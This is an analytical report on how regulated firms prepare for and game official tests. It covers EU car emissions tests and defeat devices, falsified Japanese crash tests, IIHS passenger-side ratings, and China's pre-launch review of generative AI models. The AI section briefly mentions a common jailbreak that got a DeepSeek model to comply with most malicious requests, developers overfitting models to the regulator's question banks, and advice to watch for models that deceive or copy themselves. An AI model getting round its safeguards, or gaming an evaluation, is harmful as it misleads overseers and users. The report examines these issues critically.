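Most of what carmakers did to lower their official CO2 figures was legal, even if the figures misled buyers. The rules let them choose the tyres for the coast-down test and declare 4 per cent less CO2 than they had measured.

European law has banned *defeat devices* for pollutants since well before the scandal. A 2007 regulation defines one as a design element that senses conditions such as temperature or speed and uses them to weaken the emission controls in normal use. It allows them when the engine needs protection from damage or accident, and many makers relied on this exception. Their software reduced the NOx controls in cool weather, supposedly to protect the engine, but the official laboratory never tested a car below 20 °C. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Volkswagen software that kept the emission controls fully on only between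 15 and 33 °C. The court held that a maker can't justify such a device if it would operate for most of the year under normal European conditions.

A defeat device can be illegal without being a fraud, for example if the maker described it to the authority and honestly believed that the exception applied. Volkswagen's American case was a fraud because employees hid the software and lied about it to regulators. Reynaert's data show which improvements failed to reach the road, but not which of the makers' methods a court would have accepted, so they can't show how much of his 70 per cent involved illegal methods or fraud.

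The boundary also depends on how closely someone checks. American carmakers also run their own fuel-economy tests, but the US government has long tested cars itself. In 2014 Hyundai and Kia agreed to pay a $100 million penalty for overstating the fuel economy of about 1.2 million cars, largely because they had picked favourable coast-down results instead of averaging many. According to CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017), the gap grew much less in the United States than in Europe, which the ICCT's Uwe Tietge credited to independent testing of cars in use.

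### On-road limits and a new laboratory test

Europe replaced the NEDC with the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), first for new models in September 2017 and a year later for nearly all new cars. The new cycle lasts 30 minutes, covers 23 km and reaches 131 km/h, and the car stands still for only about an eighth of the time. The rules for preparing the car are also stricter, and the laboratory corrects the result for temperature and battery charge.

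Replacing the NEDC test with the WLTP immediately removed much of the gap between official and road emissions. For cars registered in 2018, Díaz and colleagues find that road emissions exceeded NEDC values by 30 per cent but WLTP values by only about 8 per cent.

Part of that success may have been artificial. For a few years makers had to meet their targets in NEDC values, while the EU planned to set later targets as percentage cuts from their WLTP values, so a high WLTP value would make the later targets easier to meet. The campaign group Transport & Environment warned in *Ending the cheating and collusion* that makers would tune the same cars for a low result on one test and a high result on the other. In 2018 the Commission reported signs of this, such as cars that began the WLTP test with an empty battery, and the EU then changed the rules so that inflated declarations wouldn't count.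 If some early WLTP values were too high, the gap of 8 per cent was misleadingly small, and some of its later growth is only a return to normal.

For NOx, the EU also added a test on public roads. Since September 2017, a new model has had to complete a drive of 90 to 120 minutes through town, country and motorway traffic with a portable analyser attached. At first, emissions on the road could be up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, and for new models from 2020 they could be up to 1.43 times. Each drive is different, so software can't recognise the test from a fixed pattern of speeds. The rules still exclude extreme temperatures and very aggressive driving, so makers have less reason to limit emissions under those conditions.

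ADAC, the German motoring club, found that diesel models approved under this test emitted about three-quarters less NOx than the previous generation. The scandal and the diesel bans in some cities surely contributed. But after the scandal, the same firms made almost no progress on CO2, for which the EU set no on-road limit. Díaz and colleagues estimate that official CO2 emissions of new cars with an engine fell by 16 per cent between 2018 and 2023, while real emissions fell by 1 per cent. Many buyers moved to larger cars in those years, so the engines may have improved more than these figures suggest. Even so, the contrast between NOx and CO2 is the best evidence in the European record that a binding on-road test changes what carmakers work on.

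A regulation adopted in 2018 and in force since September 2020 also added checks on cars after approval. Each country must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new registrations a year, and at least a fifth of these tests must cover emissions. The Commission can test cars itself, order recalls and fine makers up to €30,000 per car. Makers still choose and pay the technical services that test their cars for type approval.

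### What the fuel monitors show

Since 2021, nearly all new cars with a combustion engine have also had to carry a monitor that records lifetime fuel use and distance. Workshops and, since 2023, vehicle inspectors read it with the owner's consent, and the data go to the European Environment Agency. Makers have to show that the monitor is accurate before a car can be approved.

The monitors settled a dispute about the earlier evidence. ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2024) used drivers' logs for about 162,600 cars and found a gap of 14 per cent for 2022. Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds* reported that the carmakers' association ACEA objected that these data were "not fully representative" and called the monitors the only official source. The Commission's first batch of monitor data then showed larger gaps, 23.7 per cent for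 petrol cars and 18.1 per cent for diesels from 2021, according to CarExpert's *The green tech that's more than three times dirtier*.

Díaz and colleagues analysed a much larger set of nearly 8 million cars and weighted it to match new registrations:

| Year of first registration | Gap for petrol, diesel and ordinary hybrid cars | Gap for plug-in hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% |
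| 2023 | 19% | 401% |

For ordinary cars, the gap is about half its NEDC peak and has stopped shrinking. Drivers' logs give a smaller gap, 12 per cent for 2023, probably because they contain few company cars. They show a similar slow rise up to 2023 and no increase in 2024. The monitors' 2023 figures are less certain because they cover only 13 per cent of that year's ordinary cars.

The gap also varied widely between brands. Over the three years it averaged 9 per cent for Toyota and 26 per cent for Renault and Fiat, although all of them took the same test. Customers of different brands drive differently, so these figures don't rank the makers by honesty. But makers currently have little to gain from a small gap, because the EU judges them only on official values. The law requires the Commission to assess in 2026 whether, from 2030, it could adjust each maker's results for the gap.

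### Plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid runs mainly on electricity until its battery runs down and then on fuel, so its official emissions value depends on an assumption about how often people charge it. Suppose a car emits 150 g/km with an empty battery and nothing on electricity. If the rules assume that owners drive 80 per cent of the distance on electricity, the official value is 30 g/km. If owners actually drive 25 per cent of the distance on electricity, the car emits about 112 g/km.

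The assumed share of electric driving, called the *utility factor*, rises with the car's electric range. A maker can therefore lower the official emissions value by fitting a bigger battery, even if customers rarely plug the car in. This is legal, and the bigger battery does extend the car's electric range, but the lower official value relies on an assumption about drivers' behaviour that the laboratory test doesn't check.

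The newest data, published by the European Environment Agency (2026) on 3 September, suggest that the gap between official and road emissions is still growing. According to T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 averaged 24 g/km in the official test and 145 g/km on the road. The figures for 2023 were 28 and 138 g/km, so official emissions fell while road emissions rose. Conventional combustion-engine cars emitted 169 g/km on the road, only 24 g/km more than the plug-in hybrids.

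Electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026) reports that the plug-in hybrids Europeans buy each year will emit about 20 million tonnes more CO₂ than their official values imply. This estimate assumes that each car is driven 240,000 km and exceeds its official value by 99 g/km, the ICCT's average for 2021 to 2023.

The EU lowered the assumed electric share in 2025 and plans to lower it again in 2027. ACEA wants the second correction cancelled, and an early draft in the European Parliament would freeze further corrections, according to New Energy World. The Parliament's vote is due in November 2026.

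## Crash safety in Japan and the United States

Drivers can check a car's official fuel consumption against their filling station receipts, but they find out how well it protects people only if they crash. Evidence on how carmakers prepare for crash tests is therefore harder to find. The best evidence comes from investigations of Japanese firms that falsified tests and from American crash tests run by an insurer-funded body.

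Japan, like the European Union, requires type approval before a maker can mass-produce and sell a model. A state laboratory judges whether the design meets the safety standards. *Toyota Announces Results of Investigation into Model Certification Applications* (2024), published on Toyota's own news site, Toyota Times, describes three ways a maker can supply test results: an examiner watches the test, the maker runs the test itself and files the results, or the maker submits suitable data from tests it ran while developing the car. The laboratory therefore depends on the maker's honesty for much of the evidence.

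### What Daihatsu did

In April 2023 Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary that makes small cars, admitted doctoring cars for side-impact tests. Its staff had cut notches into the back of the plastic door trim so that it would break without leaving sharp edges. The cars on sale did not have these notches. In May the company admitted another case, in a test where the car hits a pole sideways. Two hybrid models needed a result for each side. Daihatsu had no time or cars left to test the right side, so it filed the result of an in-house test of the left side instead.

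Four days before this second admission, the company had appointed two lawyers and a former transport official to investigate. Kaiami, Nishina and Nakayama (2023), in *Investigation Report (Summary Version)*, interviewed 147 people, surveyed nearly 3,700 and found 174 more irregular acts. In 143 of these, staff had put false information in a test certificate. In 28 they had altered a car or the test equipment, and in three they had manipulated the data. The oldest case dated from 1989, and the number rose from 2014. Some examples show how varied the acts were:

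| Test | What staff did | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Side impact, 2014–15 | Fired the airbags with a timer instead of the car's own crash sensor and control unit | The control unit wasn't ready |
| Headrest in a rear impact, 2015 | Filed the passenger seat's result as the driver's | No time to test the driver's seat, which they thought would do about as well |
| Pedestrian protection, 2014–15 | Recorded a false impact speed because the real one was above the permitted range | It saved them from explaining the excess to the examiner |
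| Frontal impact, 1998 | Replaced a reading from the official test with one from a rehearsal | The dummy's head might hit the interior and produce a failing value |

Although an examiner was watching the 1998 test, staff replaced the data on the measuring system with data they had prepared beforehand. Daihatsu's staff mostly cheated by entering false information on forms, without the kind of software Volkswagen had needed to recognise the official emissions test. In most cases they faked or skipped part of the test rather than tuning a car to score well, though the notched door trim comes closest to such tuning.

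### A step that could not fail

Kaiami and colleagues describe the people involved as ordinary employees in a desperate position. Daihatsu prided itself on developing cars quickly, and its schedules were based on every stage going right. Styling decisions and design changes tended to run late, and because certification came last, the delays left less time for it. Employees elsewhere in the company took it for granted that a car would pass, and considered it unthinkable to change the sales date because of a failed test.

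Crash testers often had only one attempt, because each test destroys a car and Daihatsu limited the number of test cars to save money. Job cuts had also left too few people who understood the rules. From 2013 a single department ran most of the crash tests, wrote the reports and used them to prepare certificates for the authorities, so nobody outside it compared the documents. The managers above it knew little about the work, and staff saw no point in taking problems to them. Daihatsu's internal hotline received 1,968 reports between 2011 and mid-2023, but hardly any concerned the testing irregularities, which came to light after someone contacted an outside body.

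Around 2020, staff warned a meeting attended by top management that the schedule would have to be longer for the test cars to include every late design change. The company added two weeks.

In the earlier two-risk model, a firm that loses a lot from a failed review spends more time testing for the faults that the reviewer looks for. Daihatsu was afraid of failing a test, yet it gave the staff responsible for testing too little time and too few cars. The model treats the firm as a single decision-maker, but at Daihatsu managers set the schedule and junior staff had to meet it. For those staff, falsifying a certificate was quicker than repeating a test, and they had little reason to expect anyone to notice.

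Daihatsu had also blurred the line between development tests and official ones by reusing as much data as possible. Kaiami and colleagues found staff who reasoned that a car that had passed a harder test during development had effectively passed the official one. This is almost the reverse of substitution, since the firm was using its internal testing in place of the required review. Daihatsu paid for the investigation, and interviewed staff had an obvious reason to blame the schedule, but its parent company, Toyota, partly accepted that explanation. In *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications, Shipment Suspension* (2023), Toyota regretted that the growing number of models it had taken from other makers since 2013 might have burdened Daihatsu.

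### Five more makers

Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) then told 85 other makers of vehicles and parts to check their records for similar cases. Five reported some. A table in MLIT's *Results of the Survey of Carmakers on Misconduct in Type Approval Applications* (2024) lists these cases, along with models that the ministry's inspectors found later.

| Maker | Models | Irregularities included |
|---|---|---|
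| Honda | 22 | False entries in noise-test certificates |
| Toyota | 14 | Airbags fired by timer, wrong impact points, parts that differed from those in production |
| Mazda | 5 | Altered cars in crash tests, rewritten engine software in power tests |
| Yamaha | 3 | Noise tests under the wrong conditions, false entries for horns |
| Suzuki | 1 | False entries for a brake test |

The number of models is a poor measure of how common the practice was. Mazda gave a more useful figure. It found irregularities in five of the 2,403 tests it examined, according to AutoInformed, a car-industry news site. But such figures depend on how well a company searches its own files. On 5 July 2024 Toyota announced that its completed investigation had found no cases beyond the seven models it had already reported. By the end of that month ministry inspectors had found seven more, according to MLIT's *Response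 to the Misconduct at Toyota* (2024). The clean reports from the other 80 firms are therefore weak evidence that those firms had no irregularities.

### Were some of the tests stricter?

Toyota argued that some of its irregular tests had been harder to pass than the official ones. At a press conference in June 2024, it said engineers had fired the Isis minivan's airbags with a timer to create more severe conditions than those in the certification test. Daihatsu's staff had reasoned similarly about the pedestrian test, since a faster impact makes a good result less likely.

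According to MLIT's list of Toyota's cases, engineers testing the Crown, a saloon, had used a timer because a wiring fault in the prototype might have stopped the airbags from working at all. In rear-impact tests of two models, Toyota had used a trolley of 1,800 kg where the rule required 1,100 kg, give or take 20. At the same speed, the heavier trolley carries 64 per cent more energy, so an engineer might reasonably consider the test stricter. In a footnote, the ministry acknowledged that the trolley was close in weight to the one in an old American standard, but pointed out that its shape differed and that the United States had abolished that standard in 2006. Inspectors also found that Toyota had put dummies in the cars contrary to the rules without reporting it, and had changed the recorded weight of one car.

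MLIT's *Report of the Panel on Preventing Misconduct in Vehicle Type Approval* (2024) gives a more general reason for insisting on the exact procedure. Under a 1958 international agreement, countries accept each other's approvals provided they all follow the same detailed test rules. If Japan accepted substitute tests that its manufacturers considered equivalent, other countries could refuse its approvals.

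That argument concerns trust between governments and doesn't settle which tests were harder. Some of the tests were probably harder on the seat belts, but if a timer fires the airbag, the test no longer shows whether the car's own sensor would have detected the crash in time. Some cases on the ministry's list can't be defended as harder tests at all. Toyota adjusted the engine controls of a Lexus RX because the engine's power fell short, and for the Camry it tested a different steering wheel from the selected one and swapped the photograph in the report.

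### What the repeat tests found

The ministry checked the affected models against the safety and environmental standards. It published the outcome in MLIT's *Results of Conformity Checks in the Daihatsu Case* (2024), MLIT's *Response to the Misconduct at Four Carmakers* (2024) and its response on Toyota:

| Maker | Models checked | Met the standards |
|---|---|---|
| Daihatsu | 45 | 42 |
| Honda, Mazda, Yamaha and Suzuki | 31 | 31 |
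| Toyota | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 84 | 81 |

Toyota's other six models had foreign approvals, so the ministry asked the foreign authorities to check them. The three models that failed were small trucks that Daihatsu, Toyota and Mazda sold under different names. They didn't meet the standard for preventing fuel leaks in a rear impact, and the ministry told Daihatsu to recall them. In December 2023, based on its own checks, Daihatsu had suspected only one breach, in a different car whose doors might not unlock after a side collision.

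So the falsified tests had mostly hidden missing or invalid evidence, and seldom a car that broke the rules. The makers' development work was evidently good enough to meet the standards in nearly every case. Approval may still have mattered, because the engineers were designing for standards they knew an outside body would apply. The ministry's checks also measured only compliance, so they can't show whether the time pressure at Daihatsu deprived its customers of protection beyond the legal minimum.

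### Reforms in Japan

The ministry had already tightened the system after scandals at Mitsubishi in 2016, Nissan in 2017 and Hino in 2022. In the inspection cases that began with Nissan, carmakers had moved unqualified inspectors off the production line on days when officials visited, so the ministry switched to unannounced visits. It also gained the power to revoke approvals obtained by fraud and to order corrections, but none of these changes exposed what was happening at Daihatsu.

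In 2024 the ministry used these powers to revoke the approvals of the three trucks and issue corrective orders to Daihatsu and Toyota that required quarterly progress reports. By then, Daihatsu had moved certification out of its development division. Kaiami and colleagues welcomed this but worried that a similar split between developing and assessing performance might exist only on paper, with the same people still working together to get cars approved. Toyota submitted its fourth progress report in September 2025 (Toyota, 2025).

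The ministry's panel concluded that stricter inspection alone had not worked, and in December 2024 it proposed three obligations for manufacturers. Each would have to commit in its company policy to obeying the law on certification, name the people responsible for this, including one at board level, and assess its own controls and report the result. The panel also wanted the state to take cars from the production line and test them, more often if a manufacturer's controls looked weak. To ease pressure on schedules, it suggested bringing new standards into force on fewer dates and opening an advice desk at the state laboratory.

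It postponed a decision on whether to impose fines linked to sales and bar offenders from applying for approval. Such a ban could stop a maker from selling even its existing models once new standards took effect, which would also hurt suppliers and dealers. When a firm is large enough, refusing it approval punishes many people who did nothing wrong, and the firm knows this, which makes refusal difficult to use as a threat.

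### American checks after sale

Taking cars from production for testing would bring Japan closer to the United States, where the government has relied on later checks for decades. American makers certify their own cars, and since 1968 NHTSA has tested cars already on sale. Federal law forbids the sale of cars that don't meet the standards, and the Japanese panel noted that American authorities can fine a maker according to the number of vehicles involved.

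An American maker has no approval test to falsify before launch. It could still certify a car that it hadn't tested properly, but outsiders would probably learn of this only if NHTSA happened to test that model or if accidents revealed a fault. By then many people would be driving the car, and the remedy would be a recall. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety*, makers completed 67 per cent of the repairs in recalls between 2010 and 2014. At that rate, a recall of 300,000 cars would leave 99,000 unrepaired. An approval test that caught the same fault would have kept all 300,000 off the road until the maker fixed it.

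Fear of a recall may still lead a carmaker to test more carefully before launch. The American Automotive Policy Council claims that many carmakers find the American system harder to satisfy than type approval. No published figures on testing budgets confirm either point.

### The side that nobody rated

The best American evidence on where engineers put their effort comes from a test that cars don't have to pass to go on sale. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, crashes new cars and publishes ratings of good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Makers advertise its awards. In 2012 it introduced the *small overlap test*, in which a car travelling at 64 km/h hits a rigid barrier with only the outer quarter of its front. According to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, the crash bypasses the main energy-absorbing structure at the front of a typical car, so a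 car needs strength in places where designers hadn't previously put much.

The institute at first tested only the driver's side. Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses in driver- and passenger-side IIHS*, small overlap tests, repeated the crash on the passenger side of seven small sport utility vehicles (SUVs). All seven had a good rating on the driver's side. The institute judges how well the passenger compartment holds its shape, what forces act on the dummy, and how the belts and airbags control the dummy's movement. Purdue Engineering's *Front-seat passengers in small SUVs face more injury risk than drivers* lists how the cars did on the passenger side:

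| Result on the passenger side | Cars |
|---|---|
| Good | Hyundai Tucson |
| Acceptable | Buick Encore, Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 |
| Marginal | Nissan Rogue, Subaru Forester |
| Poor | Toyota RAV4 |

In most comparisons in this field, it is hard to separate a test's effect from other differences between firms. Here the two sides belong to the same car, so they have the same maker, budget, launch date and federal rules. The obvious difference is that only one side had a published rating. Seven cars is a small sample, and because Mueller and Nolan chose cars with good results on the left, chance alone would make the right side look somewhat worse. But chance is unlikely to explain why six of the seven cars did worse on the right, one of them by three grades.

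The study is strong evidence that makers concentrate effort on the part of the car that the test measures. It is weaker evidence of displacement, which would require makers to have taken effort away from the passenger side. They may have strengthened the driver's side and left the passenger side as it was, so the study doesn't show that passengers lost protection.

Starting with the driver made some sense, because every moving car has one. Before the study, a spokesman for the institute told Kelsey Mays of Cars.com that the passenger seat is often empty, but that the institute expected makers to protect both sides equally when they designed a car from scratch. About 17 per cent of the people who died in American vehicles in 2013 were in the front passenger seat. Mueller pointed out that more than 1,600 right-front passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014, according to eDriving, a driver-safety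 company.

After the study, IIHS said in *Small overlap gap* (2016) that it was considering a passenger-side rating, which it introduced in 2017. For 2018 it made a good or acceptable result a condition of its highest award. In April 2018, FenderBender (2018), a magazine for car repairers, reported a round of tests in which five of seven small SUVs earned a good passenger-side rating. In the study, one of seven had. The two groups weren't the same seven models, and with numbers this small, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. But the difference is in the direction we would expect from the first study.

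The institute's older side-impact test followed a similar course. When ratings began in 2003, only about one model in five did well. Almost every current model does, including all 20 small SUVs covered by IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test*. Those 20 vehicles had a wide range of results when the institute made the impact harsher, so the old test could no longer show which cars would do best in a harder crash. The improvements makers had made on the old test still saved lives. In a 2011 study of crash records, drivers of cars with a good side rating were 70 per cent less likely to die in a side crash than drivers of cars with a poor one.

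The institute had already found a simple way to keep makers from favouring one side in its roof-strength test. It picks the side at random, so a maker that wants a good rating has to reinforce both. The American results also undermine one of Daihatsu's excuses. Its staff thought that filing a left-side result for the right side of a car posed no safety problem. The pole test involves a different type of crash, but the results for the seven SUVs show how differently the two sides of one car can perform.

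### Comparing the two countries

Japan's scandals are weak evidence against type approval. Staff can falsify an approval certificate only in a country that requires one, and the Japanese cases became public because a government looked for them. An American maker that took the same shortcuts in testing would leave no false filing for an inspector to find. Recall totals are also hard to interpret, since they rise both when cars get worse and when an agency searches harder.

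Road deaths are also a poor measure. The Congressional Research Service reports that the American fatality rate has fallen by 80 per cent in six decades, but seat-belt use, road design, drink-driving laws and medical care all changed in that time. The two countries also differ in traffic speeds, driving distances and car sizes.

The main problem with comparing the two countries is that the same companies design cars for both. Toyota's RAV4 is on the Japanese ministry's list, for a 2017 test of whether luggage stays in place in a crash, and it also did worst among the SUVs on the passenger side in America. A maker that strengthens a model for one country will often sell the stronger version in the other, so a car's results in one country can partly reflect the other country's system. A fairer test would take models that makers build differently for the two markets and put both versions through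 the same crashes, including some that neither government nor any rating body had announced.

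## Registration of generative AI in China before public launch

China's mandatory review of language models before launch began in August 2023 and is the longest-running of its kind. Like Japan's type approval for cars, it relies partly on tests that developers run and report themselves. Officials also question the models directly and can keep a service off the public market until its answers satisfy them, so the procedure is an approval in practice, although the government calls it filing.

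### Who has to file

The legal basis for registration is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. An early draft would have required every provider to apply to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, for a security assessment before offering its service to the public. The final version requires this only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023). But the requirement generally covers every chatbot and image generator that the public can use, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

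A company usually has to file with the national regulator if it trains its own model or runs an unfiled open-source model on its own servers. If its app only calls a model already on the national list, it just needs to register the app with the local office, which is simpler. A company that uses AI only among its own staff doesn't need to do either. Lawyers set out these distinctions in Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？* and note that the public rules don't specify how much extra training turns a filed model into a new one. A company that wants to retrain a filed model to make it safer for children, for example, can't be sure of avoiding a full review.

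China had 1,245 filed generative AI services and 955 registered apps and functions as of 31 October 2026, according to the latest official count, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025 there were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The regulator therefore accepted 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025.

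These totals don't show how many models officials have examined. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* explains that the list tracks families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, and later versions mostly don't appear. A model family can become much more capable after its developer files it, and the list doesn't show whether officials reviewed it again. The system also excludes services offered only abroad.

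Companies have reason to take the requirement seriously. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against misuse of AI and made missing filings and registrations one of its first targets. According to Mondaq, the first phase led to action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents, though for many kinds of violations.

### The path through two regulators

A company applies through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, and the national regulator then reviews the service. According to the compliance website Tech Jack Solutions, the application includes a security self-assessment, a list of blocked keywords, several sets of test questions, and the rules for the people who label training data. In China's older procedure for filing recommendation algorithms, the paperwork was largely a formality. For generative AI, ChinaTalk reports that the authorities test the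 model directly, in several cycles.

The best-known account of these tests is a Financial Times report from July 2024, which Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* reproduces. Officials were testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI, among others, to make sure the models "embody core socialist values". Many of the questions concerned politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping. Officials also looked at training data and safety procedures.

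Filing usually takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk. In February 2026, Beijing's city government claimed that "one-on-one" guidance had cut the average there to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). By then, 216 models had completed filing in the city. Developers learn from such guidance what the reviewer wants to see, as drug companies do from meetings with the FDA.

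### What the standard measures

The regulator's technical committee on cybersecurity, TC260, published the first detailed standard, TC260-003, in February 2024. Providers that file must assess themselves against it and submit the report, according to the text in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It adds detail but keeps the earlier standard's list of 31 risks and its main pass marks. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated the national standard as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

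The developer has to build a bank of at least 2,000 questions that could draw out bad answers, with a minimum number for each risk:

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or promoting terrorism or pornography | 8 | 50 |
| Discrimination, for example by ethnicity, gender or occupation | 9 | 50 |
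| Commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property | 5 | 20 |
| Violations of people's rights, such as privacy or health | 7 | 20 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 20 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, of which 850 concern the first two groups. The developer chooses the subjects of the rest. It also builds a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The assessment then works as follows:

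| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the main question bank | 1,000 by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions that the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
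| Questions that the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

Before collecting training data from a source, such as a website, the developer takes a random sample. If more than 5 per cent of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the developer has to leave that source out. The developer samples the data again after collecting them.

The requirement in the last row of the table prevents a model from passing by refusing every question about politics. Such a model would do well on the questions it should refuse, but the questions it should answer include ones about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroes. The developer therefore has to train the model to discuss these subjects in acceptable terms, which is harder than blocking them.

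The 90 per cent pass mark applies to the whole sample. If a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 on each of the first 17 risks, a model that fails every question on three of those risks and passes the rest would still score about 92.5 per cent. An official would probably notice a model that always promoted terrorism, but an answer that could help someone kill thousands of people counts the same in the pass rate as an insulting remark about an occupation.

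Under the standard, developers run all these tests themselves or choose an outside agency to run them, as ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* points out, and the official tests are additional. The standard is not legally binding, but companies may in practice have to follow it to complete the filing. Many of them helped draft it, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax, alongside universities and a research institute of the police ministry.

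### How developers prepare

No published figures show how many people Chinese developers assign to this work, but the standard allows a rough estimate. For a text-only service, developers check by hand 4,000 items of training data, 1,000 answers and 600 refusal questions. At two minutes each, this takes about 187 hours. Writing 3,000 questions at five minutes each adds 250 hours. The total is about eleven weeks of work for one person, so a small team could finish in less than a month. Developers presumably spend the rest of the time waiting for officials, adjusting the model and testing again.

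According to The Decoder, an employee of a Hangzhou AI company told the Financial Times that the registration tests took months and involved trial and error. Another summary of the Financial Times report, Eulerpool's *China Tightens AI Supervision with Stricter Censorship Regulations* (2024), adds that the company failed the first round without a clear reason and passed the second. This is one company's experience from 2024, and officials may have become more helpful since.

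Some developers pay outside firms to help them register. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes online vendors that promise to get a company through the filing process, and larger testing firms that sell safety as a service. A small start-up may get better testing this way than it could manage alone. But the developer chooses and pays the tester, as European carmakers do, and a vendor that promises a successful filing has little reason to look for faults that the reviewer won't check for.

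According to ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, to pass, developers generally train the model further to give politically acceptable answers and add a keyword filter that reacts to sensitive terms, such as the names of Party leaders. The standard calls for at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly.

This work changes the product that people use, so most of it isn't overfitting to the test. The regulator wants the chatbot to avoid these answers after launch too, and a filter that stays on achieves that. However, the standard suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again, and it doesn't require the training questions to differ from those in the assessment. If they are the same, the developer can raise its score by overfitting to them.

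Training a model to pass on specific questions is harder because developers have to update their question banks at least once a month and officials can ask questions of their own. A developer also can't simply train the model on the questions it got wrong if it doesn't know why it failed, which was the Hangzhou company's complaint.

### Whether registration shaped the answers

Chinese models refuse political questions more often than foreign ones, and the difference is smaller for less sensitive questions. An American government memo found more signs of censorship in each new version of the Chinese models it examined, according to The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*. This increase would be consistent with developers learning what the regulator wants, though a rival government wrote the memo.

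Registration explains only part of the political slant in Chinese models, because training data can also slant a model's answers. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers trained a model on 64,000 examples of state-scripted text. When they asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model's answer was yes, while the retrained model's answer described the country as democratic. The researchers also compared answers in Chinese and English from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and the Chinese answer was more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions 68.8 per cent of the time. Anthropic had no reason to tune Claude for the Chinese regulator, so some of the slant in Chinese models would probably exist without any review.

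There is better evidence that good behaviour in the review doesn't carry over to every other use. In September 2025, the American evaluation centre CAISI published tests of several DeepSeek models. With a common jailbreak, a wording that gets around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. CAISI ran DeepSeek's published *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, on its own computers. Anyone can download these, but they don't include the filters around DeepSeek's own chatbot, so the result is weak evidence of how the service that Chinese officials reviewed would behave.

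Foreign researchers told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese chatbots were often safer on violence, pornography and self-harm (Woo, 2025, *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule*). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, added that they could be easier to jailbreak in English. The standard requires questions in every language that a service supports, but its minimum numbers apply to the whole question bank, so a developer could meet them with few English questions.

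### Biological weapons, hacking and loss of control

None of the 31 risks specifically covers an AI system helping with biological weapons or hacking, or escaping its developer's control. A developer could include questions about weapons under terrorism or national security, but the standard doesn't require it. Question banks also measure only what a model says, so to find out whether an AI agent can break into a computer network, a tester has to give it a network and let it try.

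The general provisions of the 2024 document included advice for providers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, and for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The document set no test or pass mark for these risks. The national standard that followed has no chapter of general provisions, and its list of risks does not replace that advice.

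Chinese companies have published little on these subjects. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risks, graded seven AI companies on their safety work, and both Chinese firms, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, failed. It found substantive reports of testing for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, only from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In December 2025 the group added Alibaba and again ranked those three companies clearly ahead of the rest.

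The comparison can't show that registration displaced this work, because Meta and xAI, which don't prepare their models for Chinese officials, also fell well short of the leading three. China does have the necessary expertise. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and foreign models that covered biological and chemical risks, cyber attacks, deception and self-replication.

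### Other reasons for thin published work

Smaller companies may lack the staff to prepare for a review and do other safety work at the same time. According to press reports, DeepSeek had fewer than 200 employees in early 2025, when OpenAI had thousands. At a company that small, two months of preparing for a review could take up much of the time available for safety work. Alibaba and ByteDance are too large for this to be a convincing explanation, though their AI teams may be small compared with the whole company.

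Chinese developers may do more testing than they publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that its grades reward voluntary disclosure, which is less common in Chinese corporate culture, and that Chinese companies depend less on self-governance because the state already regulates them. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post cited an unnamed source who said DeepSeek had tested its models for risks such as self-replication and cyber attacks. DeepSeek had not published the results. Self-assessments filed with the CAC aren't public either, so a company that does a lot of work for the regulator can still appear inactive to outsiders.

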